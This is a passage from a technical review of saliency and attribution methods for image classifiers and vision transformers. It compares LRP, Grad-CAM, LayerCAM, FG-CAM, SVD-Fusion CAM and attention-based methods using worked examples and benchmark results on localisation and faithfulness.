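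Their explanation is that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs from the last layer. Suppose a mosaic contains a dog and a cat, and the last layer gives the dog's tile a relevance of 3 for "dog" and the cat's tile −1. The GridPG score is the share of positive relevance that falls in the dog's tile, which is 1 at this layer. Further down, LRP-0 might split the 3 into 10 and −7, and the −1 into 6 and −7. Each tile's total is unchanged, but the positive relevance is now 10 in the dog's tile and 6 in the cat's, so the score falls to 10/16, or 0.625. The z-plus rule would split the 3 into only positive values and the −1 into only negative values, so the score would stay at 1.

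If this is right, a pixel map from z-plus gets its localisation mainly from the last layer. It has the same positive and negative regions as the coarse map, with finer texture inside them. The randomisation experiments by Sixt and colleagues on VGG-16 also suggest this, since changing the upper layers altered the brightness of each area but hardly affected its structure.

High scores at every depth are therefore weak evidence that LRP has explained the lower layers correctly. Rao and colleagues note that such maps don't reflect the negative contributions at intermediate layers, and they leave open how to include those contributions without bringing back the noise.

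### Blurring the pixel map

The example also suggests that averaging could correct noisy maps. The LRP-0 values within each tile still add up to 3 and −1, so averaging over a wide enough area would recover the correct signs. Rao and colleagues tried this by blurring the pixel-level maps of integrated gradients and Gradient × Input with a Gaussian kernel $K$ pixels wide, with a standard deviation of $K/4$.

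On VGG19, integrated gradients computed at the pixels localised better when blurred with wider kernels. With $K = 257$, they localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explain the whole network. Their DiFull score dropped slightly because the blur spreads attribution across tile borders.

The blurred maps also succeeded and failed on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between the GridPG scores of the pixel-level method and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer, so it doesn't measure how similar the maps themselves are.

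| Pixel-level method | No blur | K = 9 | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient × Input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × Input, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

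Blurring helped Gradient × Input on VGG19 but barely on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected that the difference came from batch normalisation, which VGG19 doesn't have. In a ReLU network, the Gradient × Input values add up to the class score minus the effect of the biases, so a local sum approximates what that part of the image contributed. Batch normalisation centres its outputs around zero, so the sign of each input to the next layer is close to random. Whether a feature counts for or against the class then depends largely on the biases, which Gradient × Input leaves out. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, wider blurring kernels no longer improved the results systematically.

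Blurring still helped integrated gradients on the ResNets, probably because completeness accounts for the biases and so leaves a meaningful total for the blur to recover.

On VGG11 and ResNet-18, blurring one map also gave clearly better GridPG scores than SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies per image, except for Gradient × Input on ResNet-18. Blurring needs no extra passes through the network.

### How much of the advantage is averaging?

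On VGG19, averaging seems to account for most of Grad-CAM's advantage over integrated gradients in GridPG. Blurring the integrated gradients map closes the gap without adding information about the network, so the unblurred map must already have contained roughly the right total for each tile, obscured by positive and negative noise. The evidence is less clear on ResNet-152, where blurring also improves localisation but the correlation with Grad-CAM reaches only 0.48.

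GridPG is an especially favourable test for averaging. Each tile is 224 pixels wide, and the blur that best matches Grad-CAM on VGG19 has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, so it spreads almost no attribution across the tile borders. The result doesn't show that blurring would help separate a boat's hull from the waterline, and blurring would certainly remove any correct detail at that scale.

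A blurred pixel map and a last-layer map can look much alike, but the blurred map has the advantage of not needing the feature alignment assumption, because it follows the signal through the lower layers to the pixels. The two maps agree well on VGG19, which is some evidence for the assumption, at least on the scale of whole tiles.

Blurred integrated gradients also provide a useful baseline. If a pixel-level explanation method doesn't outperform them on some measure that rewards detail, its extra resolution adds nothing useful.

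### Which pixels stay important under noise

Anani and colleagues compared twelve methods at the pixels and the last layer with a different aim. They wanted to guarantee that small changes to an image can't change which pixels a map marks as important. They first reduce each map to two values, 1 for the top $K$% of pixels and 0 for the rest. Then they compute the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel if it almost certainly keeps the same value in more than a fraction $\tau$ of all noisy copies. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the guarantee covers every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

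$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this gives $R \approx 0.10$. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, such a change would alter each value by only about 0.00026. Strictly speaking, the guarantee applies to the averaged map, not to the one that the original method produces.

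At the input layer of ResNet-18, RISE had the most certified pixels, LRP came second, and Gradient × Input and integrated gradients had almost none. All methods were more robust at the last layer, partly because a ranking of 49 cells is easier to keep stable than one of 50,176 pixels and neighbouring pixels in an upsampled map change together.

Stable maps are not always useful. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest certification rates at the last layer of ResNet-18 because they produce almost the same grid pattern for every image, but their localisation was no better than random. Anani and colleagues therefore added a certified version of GridPG, which counts only pixels that are certain to stay in the top $K$%. With $K = 10$, LRP, RISE and occlusion had nearly perfect scores at the input pixels, as did CAM and Grad-CAM at the last layer.

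In another test, the certified pixels were deleted in order of importance. With attributions computed at the input layer, confidence dropped most steeply for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM. At the last layer, deleting the first set of pixels changed the prediction for most methods, including those with the uninformative grid pattern, so the test does little to distinguish the methods there.

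Anani and colleagues conclude that LRP and RISE offer the best balance across robustness, localisation and deletion. RISE did well here despite its inconsistent results in the tests by Rao and colleagues, possibly because averaging over noisy copies also reduces the noise from its random masks. LRP's sign-preserving effect could explain its good localisation and much of its stability, so the two favourable studies may both be measuring the same property. Each test also used only 100 images, all of which the networks classified confidently.

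### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks cover more architectures but seldom compare methods at the same layer. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks, using one standard layer per network for Grad-CAM. The only version of LRP they tested was AttnLRP, which adds rules for attention, and they could apply it only to ViT-B/16. On that network, Grad-CAM scored 0.93 in the pointing game and AttnLRP scored 0.83. AttnLRP was less sensitive to small changes in the image, scoring 0.93 to Grad-CAM's 1.94. The two methods also stopped at different layers, so these differences could come from the layer, the method or both.

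*HiLRP* (2026), which develops LRP rules for several kinds of transformer, reports that classic LRP doesn't run on any of the modern networks the paper covers. It also reports that Grad-CAM scores almost perfectly in the pointing game on convolutional networks. That game is easy when the bounding boxes are large, so these scores are weak evidence about faithfulness.

In both benchmarks, a popular alternative called faithfulness correlation couldn't separate the methods. It replaces random groups of pixels and correlates the attribution in each group with the change in the output. Nishankar and colleagues used only 20 groups per image, each with 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image. The scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what you would expect from correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. With these settings the measure is mostly noise,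 though more or larger groups might produce a usable signal.

Sparseness scores, which measure how concentrated the attribution is, are no better for comparing coarse and fine maps. Nishankar and colleagues point out that a 7×7 map can look more concentrated simply because it has fewer cells.

A fair comparison should also specify the LRP rule and its settings, since different settings of the same rule can do best on different measures. *Playing the network backward* tuned each method once for localisation and once for faithfulness. Increasing $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 2 in the epsilon rule lowered LRP's pointing-game score from 0.775 to 0.699 but improved its result on pixel flipping, a form of deletion, from 5.14 to 4.91 (lower is better). The gamma rule beat both settings on both measures, with at least 0.834 in the pointing game and at most 4.53 on pixel flipping. The plain gradient scored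 0.556 and 5.91, so the choice of rule accounts for much of the difference between LRP and gradients in results like these.

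## Ways to get finer maps without losing faithfulness

The Grad-CAM formula works at any convolutional layer. On VGG-16, moving it from the last pooling layer to the second would give a map of 56×56 cells instead of 7×7, and each cell would depend on a patch only 16 pixels wide. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got worse at each lower layer, and later tests of faithfulness show the same decline.

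### Why Grad-CAM can't simply move down

Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the decline to two problems that are most harmful in combination. The first is that early activations contain little information about the class. When they trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy generally rose with depth. The second is that Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole map, so differences between locations can come only from the activations.

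Suppose an image shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right. At a late layer, a dog channel might have activations of [2, 0] and a cat channel [0, 2]. Global weights of 1 and −0.5 for "dog" give [2, −1], which separates the animals. At an early layer, a fur channel might have activations of [2, 2]. The later layers treat fur differently in the two places, so the gradient could be [1, −0.5], and activation times gradient would again give [2, −1]. Grad-CAM averages this gradient to 0.25 and gives [0.5, 0.5], which doesn't separate the animals.

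Rebuffi and colleagues measured the effect with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on all images and 42.4% on a difficult subset, in which the object's boxes cover less than a quarter of the image and another class is present. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored below this baseline at most layers before the last.

They also proposed a method of their own, NormGrad, which doesn't average the gradient. Let $a_u$ and $g_u$ be the activations and gradients of all channels at position $u$. If a layer that merely copies its input were inserted at this point, with a weight for every pair of channels, position $u$ would contribute the matrix $g_u a_u^T$ to the gradient of those weights. NormGrad scores each position by the size of this matrix:

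$$M(u) = \lVert g_u \rVert \, \lVert a_u \rVert$$

In NormGrad, a cell scores highly if it would change the weights a lot in a training step. The norm discards signs, so evidence against the class counts as much as evidence for it. Selective NormGrad keeps only the positive products of activation and gradient before taking the norm.

Rebuffi and colleagues then combined the maps $m_j$ from several layers, either as a weighted sum or as a weighted product:

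$$M = \prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$$

One of their four weighting schemes sets $\gamma_j$ by the accuracy of the linear classifier at layer $j$, so layers that are more informative about the class get more weight. The table shows pointing-game accuracy on the difficult images, in percent.

| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
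| Grad-CAM | 82.3 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 |
| Activation × gradient | 81.9 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 77.0 | 79.1 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 72.2 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 82.2 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

The combination improved activation times gradient on both networks but lowered Grad-CAM by six points on VGG-16. The gains are small, and each figure is the best of eight combinations. However, the product with accuracy weights improved activation times gradient in all four tests, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. When layers were weighted instead by how much their features vary between images, activation times gradient lost up to 7.2 points on VGG-16.

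The combined maps look finer, but the pointing game only considers the highest point, so it can't show whether the added detail is correct.

### Relevance as a channel weight

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, kept the global channel weight but replaced the averaged gradient with relevance. They start LRP with the target's logit $S_c$ at the target class and $-S_c/(N-1)$ at each of the other $N-1$ classes. The z-plus rule carries these values down to the chosen layer, where the relevance of each channel is added up and used as its weight:

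$$\alpha_k = \sum_u R_k(u), \qquad M(u) = \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u)$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass. The z-plus rule alone distinguishes classes poorly, and the negative starting values make the map depend more on the class. The starting values add up to zero, so if the rule conserves relevance exactly, the channel weights also add up to zero and some channels must count against the class.

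Truncated relevance propagation displays $R_k(u)$ itself, while Relevance-CAM adds up a channel's relevances and multiplies the channel's activations by the total. If a channel has activations of [2, 2] and relevances of [3, 0], truncated propagation shows [3, 0]. Relevance-CAM multiplies [2, 2] by 3 and shows [6, 6], so it gives the second cell credit for evidence in the first.

Weighting activations by relevance also counts them twice, since relevance already includes them. Doubling a channel's activations and halving the weights that read them would leave the network's output and the channel's relevance unchanged, but the channel would appear twice as strongly in the map. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem because the gradient would halve, offsetting the doubled activations.

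Lee and colleagues tested 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, masking all but the highest-scoring half of the pixels. The table gives the Average Drop, which measures how much this masking lowers the class probability (lower is better).

| Method | ResNet-50, 28×28 | ResNet-50, 7×7 | VGG-16, 28×28 | VGG-16, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 23.13 | 85.43 | 23.15 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.15 | 22.03 | 86.77 | 22.98 |
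| Score-CAM | 56.59 | 21.89 | 76.11 | 21.22 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02 | 21.53 | 72.25 | 22.42 |

The choice of weights hardly matters at the last grid. At ResNet-50's finer grid, Relevance-CAM roughly halves Grad-CAM's drop, but its map is still clearly worse than a Grad-CAM map from the last layer. On VGG-16, Relevance-CAM improves only slightly on Score-CAM, and all four methods do badly.

Keeping the same number of pixels for every method removes the main flaw of Average Drop, which usually gives better scores to maps that highlight more. But half of an image is still a lot to keep, and in many photographs it would include most of the object.

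Lee and colleagues also measured how much each map overlapped the object's bounding box on ResNet-50. From the first to the last of the network's four stages, Grad-CAM's overlap rose from 0.12 to 0.34 and Relevance-CAM's from 0.30 to 0.34. Relevance-CAM's weights therefore prevent most of the loss of overlap at finer layers, but the finer maps still don't fit the box better than the coarse one.

They infer that even shallow layers contain class-specific information, because a channel weight can't separate two objects unless some feature map already does. The argument is sound, but their example image shows a zebra and an elephant, which a simple stripe detector could separate. Two breeds of dog would be a better test. On VGG-16, however, they concluded that the intermediate layers were not class-specific enough, which agrees better with Rebuffi and colleagues.

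None of the tested methods keeps a separate gradient at each position, so the results don't show that relevance gives better weights than unaveraged gradients.

### A weight for every position

LayerCAM avoids the global channel weight by multiplying each activation by its own positive gradient. In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) tested it after the fourth, third and second pooling layers of VGG-16, where the grids are 14, 28 and 56 cells wide. LayerCAM's Average Drop rose from 24.25 to 27.32 and 30.76, while Grad-CAM's rose from 44.53 to 72.89 and 83.80. Qiu and colleagues attribute LayerCAM's smaller decline in faithfulness to shattered gradients.

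LayerCAM's original evaluation tested localisation. According to figures quoted in *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025), LayerCAM found the right class and a good enough box for 47.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 43.6% for Grad-CAM. Cai and Abhayaratne also used the methods to segment objects in PASCAL VOC 2012, and scored them by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. With the best threshold for each method, LayerCAM reached 54.0%, CAM 46.5% and Grad-CAM 44.8%.

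Averaged over all thresholds, however, LayerCAM scored 26.6%, about the same as CAM's 26.8%. Fusing several layers leaves only a few points with high values and most of the object weakly highlighted. LayerCAM's advantage in segmentation therefore depends on choosing the right threshold, and someone explaining a single decision usually has no labels to help choose it.

A more serious concern is that LayerCAM depends little on the classifier. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared maps from an EfficientNet, a convolutional network, before and after randomising its classification head. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92 for LayerCAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM (activation times gradient).

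The likely cause is that LayerCAM drops negative gradients. At the last grid, this leaves a sum of feature maps with no negative weights, which tends to be bright wherever many channels are active. Replacing the head changes which channels have positive weights, but the overall pattern stays similar. The z-plus rule has much the same problem because it also ignores negative contributions. But Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran this test on LayerCAM only at the deepest layer, so its maps may depend more on the classifier at the shallower layers it was designed for.

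### Carrying a coarse map down

FG-CAM, by Qiu and colleagues, starts with the map from the last grid and traces it down to finer layers instead of computing a new map there.

It first computes the ordinary channel weights at the last grid, using Grad-CAM or another CAM method, and multiplies them by the activations without adding up the channels:

$$I_k(u) = \alpha_k A_k(u)$$

The z-plus rule then distributes these values over the layer below, and this step repeats down to the chosen layer. If that layer is the input image, the last step uses a rule adapted to the range of pixel values. Finally, FG-CAM sums the channels and keeps only the positive values.

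The table compares the methods on 2,000 ImageNet images. "Ins − Del" is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. FG-Grad-CAM starts from Grad-CAM weights and FG-Score-CAM from Score-CAM weights.

| Method | Average Drop, 14×14 | Average Drop, 28×28 | Average Drop, 56×56 | Ins − Del, 14×14 | Ins − Del, 28×28 | Ins − Del, 56×56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.53 | 72.89 | 83.80 | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
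| Score-CAM | 32.63 | 51.24 | 57.06 | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.214 |
| LayerCAM | 24.25 | 27.32 | 30.76 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 18.69 | 19.55 | 19.65 | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| FG-Score-CAM | 21.13 | 22.63 | 23.50 | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.468 |

FG-Grad-CAM's scores hardly change with resolution. The insertion and deletion tests together confirm its lead over LayerCAM, though the lead comes from insertion. On deletion alone, LayerCAM was slightly better at the two finer grids, scoring 0.085 at 56×56 compared with 0.093 for FG-Grad-CAM (lower is better).

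FG-CAM can also continue down to the input pixels, where Qiu and colleagues compared it with LRP. FG-Grad-CAM had an Average Drop of 16.81, compared with 25.48 for LRP, and an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.521, compared with 0.454. Two versions of LRP with contrastive starting values, similar to those in Relevance-CAM, did worse, at 0.376 and 0.293, apparently because they often removed important parts of the object as well as evidence for other classes.

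### Where the hybrid's faithfulness comes from

FG-Grad-CAM and the LRP baseline use the same rules below the last grid and differ only in the values they start from there, so these results don't necessarily mean that CAM is more faithful than LRP. The baseline gets its starting values by applying the z-plus rule to VGG-16's three dense layers, where Sixt and colleagues found that this rule loses class information quickly. For those layers, FG-Grad-CAM instead uses gradients, which keep negative weights.

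A better-chosen version of LRP would give nearly the same result as FG-CAM. On a ResNet, Grad-CAM's values at the last grid are the LRP-0 relevances. Apart from the final ReLU, FG-Grad-CAM is therefore LRP with LRP-0 in the head and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the two would match if FG-CAM started from activation times gradient instead of Grad-CAM. The version of LRP that localised best in tests by Rao and colleagues also combined a signed rule in the dense layers with z-plus in the convolutions. The comparison by Qiu and colleagues didn't include such a version, so it mainly shows that z-plus is a poor choice for the head.

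The class information in an FG-CAM map also has to come mostly from the starting values. Rebuffi and colleagues compared VGG-16 maps for the most and least likely classes of 1,000 images. Excitation backpropagation, which splits relevance the same way as z-plus, gave almost identical maps for both classes at every layer. Below the last grid, the rule can find the pixels that activated a highlighted cell, but it can do little to correct the choice of cell.

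The contribution of the fine detail is harder to judge. FG-Grad-CAM's nearly constant scores could mean that the z-plus rule explains the lower layers well, or that the scores depend mostly on finding the right region, which the method has already located at the last grid. A direct test would keep the starting values and replace z-plus with the flat rule, as in the LRP-CAM variant from Kohlbrenner and colleagues. If the scores stayed the same, the tests would be insensitive to the added detail. Qiu and colleagues also didn't include Grad-CAM from the last grid in their tables, so the tables don't show how much FG-CAM improves on plain upsampling.

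A denoising variant gives a further reason for caution. It subtracts each channel's mean from the starting values and keeps only the strongest patterns across channels. At the 14×14 grid, this raised the share of attribution inside the object's box from 0.51 to 0.67, but slightly reduced faithfulness as measured by insertion minus deletion, from 0.506 to 0.491.

### Multiplying maps from several layers

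Combining maps is simpler than propagating one through the network. RefineCAM, proposed in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), enlarges the maps from a chosen layer and all deeper layers to the size of the image, then multiplies them. A pixel stays bright only if every one of these maps highlights it, so the deep maps can remove noise from the shallow one. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that the product can't recover a region that the original maps missed.

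This is a serious problem if a lower layer moves a signal sideways, as in the earlier example with four patches. There the shallow map is (0, 6, 0, 0), which is correct, but the deep map is (6, 0, 0, 0), so their product is zero everywhere. FG-CAM would follow the signal back through the convolution to the second patch.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM at the shallowest layer with ARCC, a score that combines Coherency and Complexity, both taken from the earlier ADCC score, with ROAD. ROAD compares the effects of removing the least and the most important pixels. On ResNet-18, refinement raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 and that of LayerCAM from 0.52 to 0.55. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, the score fell from 0.15 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM++ and from 0.30 to 0.27 for LayerCAM. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a pixel-level gradient map, got worse on all four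 networks.

Some of the improvement may be automatic, because complexity penalises bright maps and multiplying values between 0 and 1 darkens everything except the peaks. Even multiplying a map by itself would improve this part of the score without adding information about the network.

Cai and Abhayaratne's Region-CAM uses the lower layers to find outlines. It adds up the positive gradients from several layers, clusters the feature maps into regions, and gives every point in a region that region's average value. This raised localisation accuracy on ImageNet from 43.1% to 51.7%. However, the clusters don't depend on the class being explained. If a network recognised a dog by its ears alone and the clustering put the whole head in one region, the map would highlight the whole head. This helps with segmentation but makes the explanation less faithful.

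### SVD-Fusion CAM

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues connect the choice of layers with the choice of weights. They arrange the gradients at a layer in a matrix $G$, with one row for each position and one column for each channel. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes this matrix as a sum of patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

Each pattern combines a spatial profile $u_i$ with channel weights $v_i$ and has strength $\sigma_i$. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps the first one to three patterns and multiplies the resulting matrix by the activations, position by position. Keeping all patterns gives HiResCAM. Grad-CAM amounts to using one pattern with a uniform spatial profile.

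For two positions and two channels, the gradients might be

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all activations are 1, HiResCAM scores the two positions 3 and 1. Grad-CAM averages each column and gives 2 and 2. Keeping only the strongest pattern gives 3 and 0, a more concentrated map than HiResCAM's, but it leaves out the second position's contribution.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that, among all approximations with a given number of patterns, theirs minimises an upper bound on the error in predicting how small changes in the activations affect the class score. Grad-CAM's bound is never lower than that of the strongest single pattern. HiResCAM has no error by the same standard, so the proof counts against Grad-CAM but doesn't justify dropping patterns. In their experiments, the strongest pattern contained only 30% to 35% of the gradient's total squared value.

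To fuse the maps, they take the one from the deepest layer at each chosen resolution and add them together with fixed weights. They recommend including a finer layer when the target covers fewer than about four cells of the last grid. In brain scans from the BRISC 2025 dataset, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, which is 0.9 cells of an 8×8 grid or 12.7 cells of a 30×30 grid.

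The table shows pointing-game accuracy in percent on 859 tumour images and 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. SVD-Grad-CAM, the control with global weights, also decomposes the gradients but reduces each channel to one number.

| Weights | Layers | Brain tumours | VOC photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Last layer | 20.5 | 90.0 |
| Global | Two layers | 18.7 | 90.5 |
| Separate for each position | Last layer | 25.8 | 91.2 |
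| Separate for each position | Two layers | 43.3 | 94.7 |

Fusion helped substantially only when each position had its own weight, much as in Rebuffi and colleagues' VGG-16 results. Small objects benefited most. On VOC, the gain was 21.4 points for objects covering less than 5% of the image and 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. For pituitary tumours, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 27.7%, so the map's highest point still missed the tumour in most images.

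The comparison at the last layer needs some care because EfficientNets normally end in global average pooling, which should make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree there. They probably differed because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took the feature maps before the final activation function, whose slope varies with position.

The faithfulness results are much weaker than the localisation results. On 180 brain scans, the fused map had a slightly better insertion score than HiResCAM (0.847 compared with 0.840) but a worse deletion score (0.510 compared with 0.442). On 180 VOC photographs, HiResCAM was slightly better on both. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the poor deletion score to scattered pixels, because they say removing these damages a scan less than removing a connected patch. That is hard to reconcile with Zhang and McMillan's ImageNet results, where the scattered maps of integrated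 gradients had the best deletion scores. The fused map may instead include some pixels that matter less to the classifier.

Adding maps also changes what the values mean. Under LRP, the relevances at each layer sum to the class score, apart from what biases absorb, so adding maps from two layers counts the same evidence twice. Rescaling each map first, as SVD-Fusion CAM does, removes any remaining connection to the size of the score.

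### Cost, resolution and remaining errors

Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and SVD-Fusion CAM run at similar speeds, but Score-CAM is much slower because it needs a forward pass for every channel. On one graphics card, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured 916 milliseconds per image for both Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, 944 for SVD-Fusion CAM and 7,496 for Score-CAM. FG-Grad-CAM needs an additional LRP pass below the last grid, and FG-Score-CAM needs both that pass and Score-CAM's forward passes.

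| Method | Finest grid with good results | Main errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance-CAM | 28×28 on ResNet-50, none finer than 7×7 on VGG-16 | Global channel weights, activations counted twice |
| LayerCAM | 56×56 on VGG-16 | Gradient noise, negative gradients ignored |
| FG-Grad-CAM | Individual pixels on VGG-16 | Global weights at the last grid, negative contributions ignored below it |
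| RefineCAM | Mixed results at the shallowest layer | Loses evidence that any of the maps misses |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 30×30 on EfficientNet | Weaker gradient patterns dropped, coarse map still upsampled |

FG-CAM reaches the finest resolution, and some of its remaining error is easy to avoid. Starting from activation times gradient would remove the error caused by global weights on networks like VGG-16. The missing negative contributions are harder to restore, because signed rules bring back the noise that the z-plus rule suppresses.

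The evidence for Relevance-CAM's faithfulness comes only from Average Drop and Average Increase, which use the same masked images. LayerCAM and FG-CAM also have insertion and deletion results. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out Average Drop because of its known flaws. Lee and colleagues' figures can't be compared directly with Qiu and colleagues'. At the same 28×28 layer of VGG-16, Grad-CAM's Average Drop was 85.43 in one study and 72.89 in the other, possibly because Qiu and colleagues blurred the removed pixels.

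Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset that could test fine detail more directly. It places small coloured shapes on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly, so the networks must have relied mainly on the shapes. Among the measures they tried, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers, although they used the version that doesn't fix the number of pixels. They used the dataset to judge the measures, but the same images could show whether an FG-CAM map marks the shape more precisely than an upsampled Grad-CAM map or a blurred pixel-level map.

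## Stopping early in transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a token, a list of numbers that each block of the network updates. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, makes 196 tokens from the 14×14 patches of a 224×224 image and adds a classification token, which is later used to compute the class scores. Every block contains an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer (MLP), which processes each token separately. Residual (skip) connections run around both layers. The grid stays at 14×14 from the first block to the last, so stopping early does not reduce the nominal resolution. The residual connections preserve some of each token's original content, which gives the feature alignment assumption some support, but a single attention layer can bring information from anywhere in the image to any token.

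An attention layer has several heads, and each of them computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ are linear functions of the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. Token $i$ averages the values of all tokens using the weights in row $i$ of $A$, which add up to 1. A token can receive a lot of attention without being important for the class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* points out. Even so, people often read these weights as an explanation.

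### Partial LRP for attention heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied which heads matter in a translation model whose encoder has six layers of eight heads. They ran LRP from the most likely next word down to the encoder layer of interest and stopped there, a procedure now known as partial LRP. A head's score is the sum of its neurons' relevances, normalised over the heads in the layer and averaged over many generated words. The scores need no upsampling because they are assigned to heads rather than to positions in the input.

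In each layer, a few heads got most of the relevance. Many of these attended to a neighbouring word or to a grammatically related one, such as a verb's subject. The most relevant head in the first layer attended to rare words. Its largest attention weights were low on average, so ranking heads by attention strength would have missed it.

Voita and colleagues then trained the model to switch off unnecessary heads. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable roles were removed last. This supports the LRP scores, but only indirectly, since the encoder was trained further during pruning and some roles moved to other heads.

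Normalising head scores within a layer also hides how much the whole layer matters. The scores add up to 1 even if most of the relevance bypasses the layer through the residual connection, so a head with a score of 0.5 in such a layer may matter less than one with 0.1 in another.

### Combining relevance and gradients across blocks

To turn such scores into an image map, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, compute both the relevance $R^{(b)}$ and the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the attention weights in every block $b$. They multiply the two element by element, drop negative products and average over the heads $h$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the residual connection:

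$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+$$

Multiplying the matrices of all $B$ blocks, starting with the one closest to the output, gives

$$C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

The classification token's row of $C$ has one score per patch, and these scores are arranged in a 14×14 grid and upsampled bilinearly. Attention rollout, an older method, uses the same product with plain attention weights, so its map is the same for every class.

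The product accounts for information that moved between patches. Suppose the classification token receives 0.6 from patch 1 and nothing from patch 2 in the last block, and patch 1 received 0.5 from patch 2 in the block below. A map of the last block alone assigns 0.6 to patch 1 and 0 to patch 2. The product also assigns 0.6 to patch 1, but assigns 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to patch 2. Patch 1 keeps its full 0.6 even if everything useful in it came from patch 2, because the identity matrix always has a weight of 1. The method therefore corrects only part of the alignment error.

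Multiplying relevance by the gradient also changes what the scores mean. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that the result approximates a squared relevance. If $R$ were exactly $A \odot \nabla A$, the product would be $A \odot (\nabla A)^2$, which is never negative, so evidence against the class would count as evidence for it. Chefer and colleagues instead compute relevance with a rule that favours positive contributions, so the gradient can still determine the product's sign, but the scores aren't shares of the logit.

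They tested the method on ViT-B/16 with the ImageNet validation set. Two tests mask pixels in order of score, one starting with the highest and the other with the lowest, and measure average accuracy with 10% to 90% of the pixels masked. A segmentation test measures the overlap with object outlines in 4,276 images. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, highest first (lower is better) | Accuracy, lowest first (higher is better) | Overlap with objects |
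|---|---|---|---|
| Full LRP, standard rules | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention map | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Last attention map alone | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP at the last attention map | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Relevance × gradient, last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Relevance × gradient, all blocks | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

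Partial LRP clearly beats Grad-CAM and full LRP here. For full LRP, accuracy was almost the same whichever pixels were removed first, so its ranking contained very little information. The full LRP baseline used rules designed for ReLU networks and did not correct for attention or residual connections. Its poor result is therefore evidence against using those rules in transformers, but not against full propagation in general.

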